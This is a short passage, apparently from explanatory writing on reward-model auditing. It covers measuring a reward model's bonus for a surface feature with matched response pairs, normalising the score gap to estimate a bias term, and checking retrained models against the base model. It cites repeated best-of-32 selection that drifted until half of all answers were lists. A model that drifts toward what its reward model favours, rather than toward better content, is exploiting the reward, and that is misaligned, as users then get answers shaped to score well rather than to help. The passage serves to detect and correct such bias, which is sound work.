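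By scoring matched pairs of responses that differ only in the feature, the developer can check whether the reward model gives a bonus for the feature itself or scores those responses higher because their content is better. The average difference in score, divided by the standard deviation of scores among candidates for the same prompt, estimates δ. The developer also needs this estimate to correct the scores.

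If the developer retrains the model on the winners, the audit should compare each new model with the original base model as well as with its own candidates. In the earlier example of repeated best-of-32, each round changed the share of lists only slightly, but after eleven rounds half of the answers were lists.
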